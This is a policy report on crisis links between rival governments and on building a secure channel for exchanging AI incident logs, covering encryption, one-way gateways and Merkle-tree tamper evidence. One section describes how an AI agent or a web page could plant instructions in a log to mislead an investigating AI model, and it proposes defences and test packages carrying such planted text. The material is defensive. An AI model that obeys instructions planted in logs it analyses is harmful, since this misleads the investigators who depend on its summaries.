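This arrangement is the closest precedent for running a data line alongside a warning line. The governments separated the links by function without building three new systems, since inquiries went over the centres' existing connection and the voice line became part of the hotline.

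There is no known use of the inquiry link before the 2016 American presidential election. On 31 October, eight days before the vote, Washington sent Russia a message over the cyber link. The Obama administration had already concluded that Russia was behind the theft of e-mails from the Democratic Party, and Obama had confronted Vladimir Putin in person. An NBC News report on NBC Philadelphia's site quoted the message as saying that international law applies "to actions in cyberspace" and that the United States would hold Russia to that law. A columnist quoted by Voice of America wrote that the senders had used a template designed for crisis communication.

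The fullest account is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. The committee knew of eight messages, four each from the United States and Russia, only three of them substantive. The first American message alluded to a 7 October public statement blaming Russia and to the scanning of state election systems. The United States later sent technical information about the activity. Russia replied that it was not involved and had suffered some of the same attacks.

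Russian officials have described the exchange differently. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017), Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council called the first request "vaguely-worded" and said it repeated media reports. He said the Americans did not send a detailed request, with network addresses, until early 2017, and that Moscow answered it exhaustively. The committee's account partly supports his complaint, since the first message relied on information the Americans had already published. An American intelligence official also told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it included no clear limit or consequences. If Khramov's dates are right, the technical evidence meant to help protect the election arrived after it was over.

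It is hard to show that the link stopped anything. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, thought the American warnings as a whole had some deterrent effect, but the committee found that they may or may not have tempered Russia's behaviour. Days before the vote, Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 e-mails carrying malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida. Rice's aim for the cyber link itself was more modest. Moscow often objected that Washington did not use official channels, and a message over the link met that objection without escalating the dispute.

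Electrospaces argues that a political warning was the wrong kind of message for this channel, which existed to exchange technical information about intrusions that one side might mistake for an attack. The hotline probably seemed too dramatic, and a telephone call would not have preserved the exact wording. The choice is understandable, but it made the inquiry link's first known message in effect an accusation, and the recipients had good reason to treat later technical data as part of it.

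In 2016 the victim sent data to the government it suspected, as Washington would if it passed the GTG-1002 logs to Beijing. In the hospital case, the suspected side supplies the data. The 2016 failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer's logs would persuade anyone, but it suggests that a government determined to deny responsibility will not confess when shown evidence.

The correspondence later became part of the dispute. A Russian cybersecurity official said his agency was ready to publish it if Washington agreed (Fox Business, *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*). Governments that exchange AI logs would need to agree beforehand on who may publish what, because a developer will hand over less if it expects its records to become public.

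The American centre has continued to handle few cyber notices. Figures that its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov show 26 sent or received between 2017 and 2022, including those under a wider European arrangement, compared with almost 13,000 notices under New START. The centre first used the European arrangement to report on the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organisations through a software update, and it now shares data with partners about who was behind an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Hotlines for the Digital Age* adds that in 2021 the Biden administration said it regularly communicated with Russia about cyber incidents, including ransomware.

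### Washington and Beijing

The crisis links between the United States and China have a much worse record. The two countries have had a leaders' line since 1998 and a link between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

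China did not formally suspend the defence link in either case. But in 2022 it cancelled several other military talks in protest at the visit, and Elmgren and Koh say this made the link effectively unusable. This is one reason they want civilians to run an AI channel. The link's 48-hour notice period would rule it out for most AI incidents anyway. In the hospital case, the first conversation would take place on the third day, after A had sent its technical indicators and when B was asking for full logs.

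The silence looks more like a political choice than a technical failure, so better equipment alone would not have prevented it. A written channel still has an advantage over a phone line, because a leader who does not want to be seen talking to the other side can refuse a call, but an e-mail arrives anyway. Technicians can read the attached file while their superiors decide how to reply.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov doubt that Beijing would easily accept this, because the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant supervision from above. But they also point out that China already exchanges military information with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan under agreements of 1996 and 1997, including yearly data on forces near their shared borders. Russia sends its notices through its risk reduction centre, though it is unclear whether China has a comparable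 one. China and Russia also notify each other of missile launches. China has evidently managed to exchange data on a schedule with a neighbour it once fought.

### Nuclear accidents: when a company has the data

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a system for reporting nuclear accidents that resembles an AI evidence exchange in one way the missile links do not, because private companies own many of the world's reactors. The system dates from the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Soviet government did not admit the accident for two days, and by then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September.

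Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a member government must promptly tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries at risk about an accident that could spread radiation across a border. The data it must supply include the time and place, the facility, the known or assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, and the results of radiation monitoring. The government must update this information as the situation develops and answer reasonable requests for more. Officials now submit reports through a secure IAEA website, and an emergency centre in Vienna has staff on call around the clock. A companion system collects readings from radiation monitors, and the agency runs regular exercises.

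If a private reactor leaks, the operator has the readings, but national law requires it to report to a regulator, whose government then passes the information to other countries. Those countries can also compare the report with measurements from their own monitors. Neither reporting nor independent monitoring is mature for AI. Reporting duties are patchy, and a victim can examine its own networks but has no instruments of its own to detect a dangerous agent elsewhere.

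The system still depends on the government concerned being willing to cooperate. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material not naturally found in the air. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported an accident that could explain it. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Shared data helped narrow down the source without any admission, which the cyber exchange of 2016 did not achieve.

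### CATALINK, a network that does not exist yet

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has been working since 2019 on CATALINK, a crisis link that several nuclear-armed countries could use together. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) describes it as an addition to existing bilateral lines. It would run on a mesh network, in which many devices pass messages to one another and reroute them if some devices fail. Technical experts at a November 2024 workshop recommended spreading these devices widely and looking into satellites in case a crisis damaged equipment on the ground.

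The Institute for Security and Technology emphasises simple equipment, open designs, and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as specified. Open designs matter because neither of two rivals would trust a sealed device made by the other. The workshop participants also wanted Russian and Chinese experts to comment on the plans. But CATALINK is still a concept, and demand from governments has been weak. The institute's *Mapping Nuclear Risk Reduction Implementation Pathways* (2023) noted that the five nuclear powers recognised by treaty publicly supported stronger crisis communications but had yet to take concrete steps towards them.

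In an AI incident, a network like this would be most useful for sending the warning. If an agent had damaged one country's telecommunications, a short message might need many possible routes, but governments could usually send the logs after engineers had repaired the connection.

| Link | Parties | Medium | Content | Routine use | Record in crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | United States, Russia | Teleprinter, later fax, now e-mail | Leaders' messages, later also maps and charts | Test messages | Used in several Cold War crises |
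| Risk reduction centres (1987) | United States, Russia; the US centre has over 50 other partners | Fax, then encrypted e-mail with chat | Treaty notices in fixed formats | Tests every two hours; about 2,000 New START notices a year until 2023 | Explained the US alert in 2001; still open after 2022 |
| Cyber links (2013) | United States, Russia | The centres' e-mail, a voice line, exchange between response teams | Inquiries and technical indicators | Little known | Eight messages in 2016–17, ending in denial |
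| Leaders' line (1998) | United States, China | Telephone | Conversation | Little known | Calls reported unanswered in 1999 and 2001 |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | United States, China | Telephone, with 48 hours' notice | Conversation | Calls by appointment | Reportedly helped in 2020; dormant in 2022 and 2023 |
| IAEA notification system (1986) | Over 100 countries | Secure website and emergency centre | Accident reports and radiation readings | Regular exercises | No country admitted the 2017 release |
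| CATALINK (proposed 2019) | Nuclear-armed countries | Mesh network | Crisis messages | None | Not built |

### What carries over to AI evidence

The contrast between the risk reduction centres and the US-China telephones is the best argument for routine use. The comparison is imperfect because Washington and Moscow had treaties that obliged them to send something every week, and they had come closer to nuclear war than Washington and Beijing. An AI line would need its own routine messages. Minor cases should provide enough of them, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has notified about its agents. These cases would let staff practise reading each other's logs while little was at stake, and in quiet months they could exchange invented ones.

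Agreed formats would carry over well to the first message and the technical indicators, which are short items such as times, addresses and hashes. If those fields had standing approval, a duty officer could send them at night without consulting a minister. A fixed format would help less with the full log, because transcripts vary much more than missile notices, which always have the same few fields.

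The events of 2016 support using separate lines for technical evidence and political messages. Threats and demands should go through leaders or diplomats. If officials send them over the technical line, the people at the other end will start passing every file to their lawyers and intelligence services before anyone tries to use it. The lines could still share cables and buildings, as the 2013 links did.

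The missile precedent fails on ownership because, as Al-Sayed argued, governments know their own missiles but depend on companies for the facts about AI. A government that receives a missile notice can also check much of it independently. Gottemoeller told TIME that the United States did not depend on notices alone to understand Russia's nuclear forces. A foreign government has no comparable way to see inside an AI company's computers.

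Because governments depend on companies for AI evidence, a test of the line should include the companies. The messages that Washington and Moscow exchange every two hours show that staff at both centres are awake and the connection works, which is enough when the centre's own government has the facts. A useful drill for AI evidence would begin with a night-time call to an engineer at a developer and end when a technician in the other country had opened the right log and could say what the agent did.

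## How would a secure data line be built?

On the third day of the invented hospital case, B asks for the log of run 58213. The company in A keeps it in an evidence store, a protected archive of the records it saved on the first morning. Before analysts in B can read the log, people in the two countries have to export, label, sign, encrypt and transmit it, then quarantine it, check it and confirm its arrival. Every step takes time in a crisis, so a step should be included only if it prevents a particular failure.

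No public design exists for a secure data line between rival governments, but most of the parts it would need are either ordinary internet standards or equipment that power plants and armed forces already use.

### Keeping warnings separate

The data line should have its own computers, accounts and connection, separate from those used for warnings. On a shared computer, a large transfer could delay a warning, and a malicious file could disable the machine.

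A cheaper option is to send everything over one line and give warnings priority. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the US government does this with CRITIC, a system for alerting the president and other top officials to urgent threats. CRITIC cables automatically take precedence over others. A similar rule would deal with congestion, but it wouldn't help if a bad file had crashed the computer that sorts the messages.

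The two governments can also use each line to check the other. When A sends the package over the data line, its duty officer sends the package's hash over the text line. An intruder who controlled only the data line could swap the package, but the hash would no longer match. If B suspects that a warning on the text line is forged, it can ask for a signed confirmation over the data line. To deceive B, an intruder would have to control both lines and steal A's signing key.

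The package would take this route:

```
A's evidence store
   | one-way gateway
A's sending machine
   | data line
B's receiving machine
   | one-way gateway
B's quarantine machine  ->  B's analysts
```

A one-way gateway, or data diode, has a light source on one side of a fibre and only a light sensor on the other, so nothing can travel back. Nuclear plants use such gateways to send readings to outside offices without giving intruders a way in. A needs one so that nobody can reach into the evidence store through the line, and B needs one so that a malicious log can't send anything out of quarantine. Computers normally confirm each piece of a file as it arrives, but they can't do this through a diode, so the sending side has to repeat the data or add extra data from which the other side can rebuild missing pieces.

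The governments also need a route that avoids any network the incident may have compromised. An AI agent that has taken over part of a developer's systems might be able to read or block whatever passes through them, and a cloud provider that hosts both the developer's logs and the data line would be a single point of failure. A could instead send the package to its embassy in B over its own satellite link, and a diplomat could hand it over on a memory stick. This works only if the protection is in the file itself rather than the connection.

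### Packing the log

B asked for one run, so the company should export that run and whatever B needs to understand it. Exporting too little would repeat the problem with OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, and exporting everything is impractical. The company should also remove any access keys that still work. It should write the export as plain text, because many document formats can contain programs that run when someone opens the file.

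Each package then needs a label that a stranger can understand at three in the morning. For the hospital case it might look like this:

```
package    A-017, delivery 3
incident   Hospital network in B, first reported 09:00 UTC
for        Government of B
contents   run-58213.log   5.1 MB   hash (64 characters)
           run-58219.log   3.8 MB   hash (64 characters)
removed    Two access keys (hashes supplied)
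sharing    Amber, strict
test       No
```

Without the "removed" line, analysts in B could mistake a deliberate cut for a gap in the record, or for an attempt to hide something. The last line keeps anyone from mistaking a drill for an incident.

For the contents, governments would not need to invent a new format, though none of the existing ones covers everything.

| Format | What it can carry | Main gap |
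|---|---|---|
| STIX | Network addresses, file hashes, accounts, malicious software, and the links between them | No standard place for prompts or a model's reasoning |
| TAXII | STIX data, over an encrypted web connection | Needs two-way traffic, so it has to stop at a one-way gateway |
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | The steps of an AI run, with times, model names and tool calls | Usually leaves out the text of prompts and answers unless the developer switches it on |
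| Traffic Light Protocol | A label saying how widely the receiver may share something | Nobody can enforce it |

STIX is a common language for describing cyber threats, and TAXII is a method for sending STIX data. They suit the technical indicators in the second delivery because security teams can load a STIX file into the tools that search their networks. Extensions to STIX could cover prompts, but both governments would have to agree on the extensions first.

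OpenTelemetry is an open standard that software companies use to record what their programs do. Its conventions for AI, which were still changing in 2025, record each model call or tool call as a step with a start time, an end time and a link to the step that caused it. With records like these in earlier incidents, the investigators at OpenAI would not have had to estimate when the agents acted, and the company in A would have seen run 58213 hand over the file copying to a second agent. But B can't learn why the agent did it from a trace that omits the text of the prompts, so the package needs the transcript too.

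The Traffic Light Protocol has four labels. Red restricts information to the individual recipients, amber to their organisation and its clients, and green to a wider community, while clear allows anyone to see it. A strict version of amber leaves out the clients. The labels were made for companies and security teams, and they fit governments awkwardly. An official who received a red file could not show it to a minister, and "organisation" might mean one ministry or the whole state. The governments would have to agree in writing on what these terms mean. The logs should probably be shared as strict amber and the indicators as green, because hospitals need to see the addresses to search for them.

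### Signing, sealing and exchanging keys

The company signs each log, and A's government signs the whole package. The company's signature lets B check that officials did not edit the log after receiving it, and the government's signature lets B confirm that A authorised its release. The government's signature should also cover the recipient, the incident number and the time of sending, so that nobody can resend an old package as a new one.

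Once the files are signed, A's software generates a random key for this package alone, encrypts the files and signatures with it, and then encrypts the key so that only B can recover it. The signatures stay with the logs after B decrypts the package, so B can later show the signed logs to a court or an outside expert.

All of this depends on B having A's real public keys. The safest way to exchange keys is for officials to meet, hand them over on a disc or card, and read each key's hash aloud while the other side compares it with the one on its screen. Unlike the code tapes that the Cold War embassies had to keep secret on the journey, public keys can be seen by anyone, but the receiver has to be sure whose they are.

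Each side should hand over at least two keys at that meeting, one for current use and a reserve whose secret half stays in a safe, disconnected from any network. If a thief steals A's current key, A reports the theft over the text line and switches to the reserve, which B already has. Without a reserve, A would have to send a new key during a crisis, and B could not tell it from a key sent by the thief. Keys should also expire, perhaps every year, so that staff get used to replacing them.

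### Which ciphers would both sides accept?

The two governments use different families of ciphers. American agencies use NIST standards, and China has SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encrypting data. Yang (2021), in *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3*, explained how to use the Chinese ciphers in TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. Yang wrote that they were becoming mandatory in China, although the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, did not endorse their use with TLS.

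The harder choice is how the two sides agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be recording. A large quantum computer could break the older methods, including SM2. Nobody knows when one will exist, but *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) explains that the danger has already begun because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A hospital log may contain patient records that will still be sensitive in thirty years.

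In 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard designed to resist quantum computers. Engineers usually run it alongside an older method and derive a single key from both, because newer methods may turn out to be breakable. In 2022 researchers using an ordinary computer broke SIKE, another method meant to resist quantum attack. Major web browsers already combine old and new methods by default, according to *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026).

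*Hybrid Post-quantum Key Exchange SM2-MLKEM for TLSv1.3* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that combines methods from both rivals, China's SM2 curve and the American ML-KEM-768. One computer sends 1,249 bytes (65 for SM2 and 1,184 for ML-KEM), and the other replies with 1,153. Each method produces a 32-byte secret, and the computers join the two secrets and feed the result into the usual TLS process. An eavesdropper would have to break both methods to read the traffic. The design has an official identification number, but the draft expired in May 2026 without becoming a standard.

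This is a better basis for an agreement than asking either side to adopt the other's cipher, and events in late 2026 strengthened the case for it. On 2 December, three American agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some ciphers in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical results that it said reduced its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type of mathematics ML-KEM is based on. It was unclear whether the agencies were referring to that work, and they left the ML-KEM standard unchanged.

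Some details of the discoveries are still secret. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but added that he could not say everything yet, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. If Washington now proposed a cipher, Beijing would have to wonder whether the Americans knew of a flaw in it. With a combined exchange, each side can distrust the other's half and still rely on its own. However, a quantum computer would break SM2 and leave only ML-KEM. A single programming error can also make both ciphers fail if they are in one program, a risk that *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* raises about a related kind of system. Each government should therefore write its own software and test it against the other's.

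American rules for national security systems call for the larger ML-KEM-1024, so the draft's ML-KEM-768 might not qualify if the US government classified the line as such a system. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, also directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms, which might make its negotiators reluctant to accept a mixture.

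The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) limits commercial ciphers to information that is not a state secret. The ciphers that protect state secrets are secret too, so China could not share them with the United States. If Chinese officials classified an evidence package, they could not lawfully encrypt it with a cipher the Americans could also use. Both sides would therefore need to send only unclassified material over the line, which is another reason to leave out the governments' own assessments.

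Whatever encryption the governments choose will need replacing. The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* (2026) reported in March that China was preparing its own standards and exploring methods based on lattices without the special structure. An IETF draft, *ECDHE-SCloud+ for TLS 1.3* (2026), would add one such method, SCloud+, to web connections. But a company quoted in The Standard's *Chinese cybersecurity stocks surge amid growing fears about data security* said the Chinese standards had not appeared by December. *Κρυπτογράφηση*, on the Greek site madata.gr, reports that researchers testing China's 119 candidate methods collected 556 security findings in two months. Public testing is meant to produce such findings, but a crisis line should not rely on the candidates yet.

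As a fallback, the governments could exchange random keys by courier, as was done for the first hotline. A package encrypted with a truly random key of the same length is unreadable without that key, however powerful an eavesdropper's computer is. A pocket-sized drive holding one terabyte of random data would cover about 160 packages of 6 gigabytes. Staff must never use any part of the data twice, and anyone who secretly copied the drive could read everything encrypted with it. Despite these risks, keeping sealed drives in both capitals would be a cheap precaution in case a cipher fails.

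### Opening the package

B has good reason to treat the package as dangerous even if it trusts A. The log of a break-in contains the commands the intruder used, and some software can act on such text. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text. An analyst who loaded a hostile log into a vulnerable tool could have set off the same attack on B's network.

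The receiving machine should therefore pass the package through the gateway unopened. The quarantine machine, which is connected to nothing else, holds the secret key that decrypts it. Staff there compare the package's hash with the one on the text line, decrypt the package and check the signatures. They unpack the files under a size limit because compressed data can expand enormously. One well-known test file grows from 42 kilobytes to about 4.5 petabytes if a program unpacks every layer. Analysts work on a plain-text copy, and technicians wipe the machine before the next package.

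B will probably want an AI model to read the longest transcripts, as the investigators at OpenAI did. A web page that tricked the agent in A could also trick this model when it appears in the log. The agent could also have written something in its log to mislead investigators, such as an instruction to ignore the second login. B should give the model no network connection and no tools, so that following a planted instruction can at worst produce a bad summary. To catch bad summaries, staff can give the same log to a second model from another developer, require both models to cite the entries they rely on, and check those entries. Both models could still overlook the same thing, so the most important runs need a human reader.

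B then acknowledges the package over the text line, since nothing can return through the gateway. A useful reply repeats the hash that B computed and lists which files opened and which did not. Without it, A might assume that B was ignoring the evidence, and B might conclude that A had deliberately sent a damaged file. The form should have separate entries for "received", "readable" and "signature valid", but none for "explanation accepted", because officials will answer faster if they aren't conceding anything.

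### A European system that does much of this

CYBER-BRIDGE, a 36-month EU-funded project, has designed a system for moving evidence of cyberattacks between countries. Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues (*The CYBER-BRIDGE project*, 2026) want one record to serve as a threat warning, a regulatory notice and forensic evidence. Analysts now often have to enter the same facts into separate tools.

In one worked example, a scan finds a critical flaw in a public portal. The system sends the details to partner response teams through STIX and TAXII, with a Traffic Light Protocol label that restricts sharing, and an AI model drafts the early warning that EU law requires within 24 hours. The system stores the scan, the flaw's details and the AI's draft in a record that uses linked hashes and trusted timestamps to reveal later changes. If AI output becomes evidence, the record is meant to include the model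 that wrote it, the sources the model used and the human reviewer's decision.

The most useful idea for rival governments is the exported evidence pack, which includes the limits on sharing and the legal basis for the transfer. A partner can check the pack's integrity offline, without access to CYBER-BRIDGE. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to install the other's software to read its evidence, so the receiver must be able to check the pack with its own tools.

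Other parts would not transfer as well. Outside users such as auditors and police enter through "magic links", which log in whoever clicks on them. This saves time between friendly agencies, but officials who expect attacks from the other government should not click links it sends. The project also operates under common EU law, and its threat model includes hackers and dishonest insiders but not a government that falsifies the evidence it sends.

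Kekatos and colleagues have not yet published any test results. They plan five pilots, including one with a national cybersecurity authority and one with law enforcement, each with a simulated attack. The targets include at least 50 evidence items per pilot and trusted timestamps on all admissible items. The pilot's timestamp service does not yet have qualified status under EU law, so the packs would support national legal procedures without replacing them. For now, CYBER-BRIDGE shows that engineers can specify most of the path. The pilots still have to test whether the system works under pressure or saves effort.

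### How long it takes, and what to send first

The Hugging Face attack gives a rough idea of the largest package a government might need. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the logs of its roughly 1,200 agents had 5 million tokens each, at 4 bytes a token:

- 1,200 agents × 5 million tokens × 4 bytes = 24 gigabytes
- compressed to a quarter of that = 6 gigabytes, or 48 billion bits
- 48 billion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes

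A connection of 10 megabits per second is slower than many home connections. The backup route might be much slower, so the table also gives times for a satellite circuit of 64 kilobits per second. All the sizes are assumptions.

| Item | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 64 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification with hash | 1 kilobyte | Under a millisecond | An eighth of a second |
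| Indicators and an index of all runs | 300 kilobytes | A quarter of a second | 38 seconds |
| Log of one agent, compressed | 5 megabytes | 4 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Logs of 1,200 agents, compressed | 6 gigabytes | 80 minutes | Almost 9 days |

Even the full set would take little more than an hour to send on a modest line, so the main difficulty would be reading it. The 1,200 logs would contain 6 billion tokens, or roughly 4.5 billion words of English. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 150 years to read them. Sending OpenAI's 50 petabytes of records would make things worse, since transmission alone would take more than 1,200 years at 10 megabits a second.

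A should therefore send the notification and hash first, then the indicators with an index of every run that might be involved, giving each run's task, start and end times, and size. At 200 bytes a line, an index of 1,200 runs comes to 240 kilobytes. B can use it to choose which logs to request, instead of depending on A's judgment of what matters. A should next send the logs of the runs that touched B's systems, and can send the rest overnight or by courier. Splitting the large transfer into numbered parts of 100 megabytes, each with its own hash, would let the two sides resume after an interruption and send small urgent files between parts.

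### Staff, translation and tests

Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. Each country would need at least a duty officer and a technician on duty at all times, or about ten people, plus translators and analysts on call. Paul Triolo told VOA that the technical staff for the channel could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Ten people is a lot for a line that would rarely be used, so the same staff could also handle incidents with friendly countries, which would give them more practice.

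Governments need written procedures before better equipment. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance but only sixth in cost-effectiveness, while playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third in cost-effectiveness. The exercise mainly concerned cooperation among AI labs, industry and government, but a playbook for two governments would also be much cheaper than a network.

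The fixed fields are easier to translate than the logs, because times, addresses and hashes are the same in both languages. In logs, programmers write that they "killed" a process or "injected" a value, and a literal translation could make routine maintenance sound like an attack. An agent's reasoning may also switch between English and Chinese. Machine translation is good enough to find the relevant passages, but a translator who knows software should check any sentence that might influence a decision about retaliation. The original text has to stay beside the translation so that B can check it when a phrase looks odd. A shared glossary of a few hundred terms would prevent many of these misreadings.

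Regular tests should use dummy packages that follow the whole route. A small daily package would show that the keys still work and that someone is available to acknowledge the hash. A monthly 6-gigabyte package of invented logs would test the gateways and the backup route. Some packages should be deliberately faulty, with an expired key, a hash that doesn't match the text line, or a missing part. Others could contain an instruction planted for the AI reader and the EICAR file, a harmless line of text that antivirus programs treat as a virus.

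*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes how responders from two wary neighbours, Israel and Jordan, rehearsed a joint response to a simulated earthquake and wrote a common procedure for it. It proposes a similar agreement among AI labs, cloud providers and regulators, covering which incidents to report, how to preserve the evidence and who may see it. Governments should also rehearse using the data line, sometimes on a public holiday with the usual technician away and the main connection unplugged.

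## How can the receiver tell that a log has not been changed?

In the hospital case, the hash in A's nine o'clock message covered only one of the two agents' logs. The company had also computed it after learning of the break-in, by which time someone could already have rewritten the log. A company can largely remove both weaknesses by continuously hashing all its agents' logs and sending the hashes to someone outside the company. The methods are decades old, and web browsers and nuclear monitoring stations routinely use them.

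### From single entries to one root

Logging software starts by computing a hash of each entry. The sender and the receiver have to agree on exactly how to write an entry, because "02:17:41" and "2:17:41" give different hashes for the same moment. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a draft design for recording what AI agents do, calls for fixed rules for field order, character encoding, times and marking removed text.

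Separate hashes reveal a changed entry but not a missing one. The software can therefore include each entry's hash in the next entry, forming a chain. If somebody deletes step 212, the hash in step 213 no longer matches the entry before it. But a forger who controls the whole log can recompute the chain from that point on, so the chain protects only the entries up to the latest hash that somebody else holds. Checking a single entry can also require a lot of data. To connect the first of 1,048,576 entries to the last, the company would have to send more than a million hashes, or about 34 megabytes.

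A Merkle tree needs far less data. The software joins the entries' hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, remains.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy method with two-digit hashes. To join two of them, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Suppose four entries from the hospital log have the toy hashes 14, 47, 83 and 26:

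```
                    root 30
                  /         \
               71             31
              /  \           /  \
            14    47       83    26
            |     |        |     |
          task  login   copying  records
          set           handed   system
                        over     shut down
```

The 71 comes from 3 × 14 + 7 × 47 = 371, the 31 from 3 × 83 + 7 × 26 = 431, and the root from 3 × 71 + 7 × 31 = 430.

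Suppose B already holds the root, and A wants to show that the third entry, in which the agent hands the file copying to another agent, belongs to the log. A sends that entry and two hashes, 26 and 71. B hashes the entry and gets 83, joins 83 and 26 to get 31, and joins 71 and 31 to get 30. This matches the root, so the entry was in the log. If the company had altered the entry and its hash had become 58, B would have got 56 and then 05 instead of 30. B does not need to see the other three entries, so A can also use the tree to show part of a log while keeping the rest private.

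A forger could beat the toy method in minutes by trying false entries until one gave the right root, but this would not work against real 32-byte hashes.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries a hash tree can hold, so 20 levels are enough for 1,048,576 entries. Proving that one of them is in the tree takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the tree held the roughly 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged on their message board, a proof for one item would need at most 17 hashes.

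The company then signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries. But the company could backdate its signature. An outside timestamp service solves this by adding the time from its own clock to the root and signing both, without seeing the log. Haber and Stornetta published practical methods for this in 1991, and a standard format for such timestamps has existed since 2001. B can also countersign the root to confirm when it arrived. If B later claims to have received a different root, A can produce B's signature.

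### Before or after the incident

A deposited root proves that the log existed in that form by the time the outsider received it. In the hospital case, somebody set the agent's task at 21:05, and the agent logged in to the hospital at 02:17. A root deposited at 21:10 would have fixed the record of the company's instructions five hours before the break-in. Another at 02:20 would have covered the login and the agent's reasoning about it. The hash that A sent at 09:00 proves only that nobody has changed the log since then, so somebody had more than six and a half hours to rewrite the record of the login.

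Early deposits matter most when B suspects a cover-up. In the earlier invented example, a matching log cut B's estimate of a deliberate attack from 30% to about 10%, assuming a guilty government had a 20% chance of faking a match. If early deposits reduced that chance to 5%, the estimate would fall to about 3%.

Roots are small enough to deposit often. One every ten minutes makes 144 a day, which take up less than 30 kilobytes at about 200 bytes each, including the signature and time. But an agent can do a lot in ten minutes, so Brömme would deposit routine entries in batches and register important events, such as the use of an outside tool, a change of access rights or a transfer of data, immediately and one by one.

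Immediate deposits would reveal information to a rival. If Beijing received a burst of roots from an American developer at three in the morning, it would know that something unusual was happening there. A fixed timetable avoids this and makes a missing root easy to notice. Roots that can't wait for the next scheduled deposit could go to a neutral timestamp service that keeps them private until somebody needs them.

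The choice of depository is harder between rivals than between friends, because each side will doubt any office that the other can pressure.

| Where the root goes | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An office of A's own government | Easy to arrange | A could order it to backdate a root |
| B's government | B can rely on its own records | Other countries have only B's word, unless A signed the root |
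| A timestamp service in a neutral country | Neither side controls the clock | It could fail, or give in to pressure |
| A public blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers | Very hard for one government to rewrite | Entries can take time to become final |
| A newspaper notice | Nobody can recall every printed copy | Once a day at best |

Using several depositories is better than looking for a perfect one, but it makes fraud possible. A company could write two logs, one showing an accident and one showing an attack ordered by a rogue employee, deposit the root of each with a different depository, and later produce whichever log suited it. Depositories therefore have to compare what they hold and accept only one root from each company for each period.

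### What web browsers already check

The largest system for catching this kind of fraud protects websites. When a patient opens the hospital's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement from a certification authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. If hackers take over an authority, they can issue a certificate to an impostor without the hospital knowing. Certificate Transparency makes this visible by putting certificates in public logs whose operators may add entries but not change or remove them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the steps:

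1. The authority sends the certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed delay.
3. The browser rejects certificates that come without such timestamps.
4. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the new root.
5. Monitors download the new entries, check them against the root, and look for certificates that should not exist.

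Version 2.0 is experimental. Chrome has accepted logs built to the first version or to a newer design, according to DeBlasio's *Discussion* (2025), a post from the Chrome team.

A monitor that saved an old root can also check that entries have only been added since then. Suppose the toy log above gains three more entries, which join to give 52. The new root is 54, the last two digits of 3 × 30 + 7 × 52 = 454. Anyone who kept the old root, 30, needs only the number 52 to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes take a few more hashes, but the proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21.

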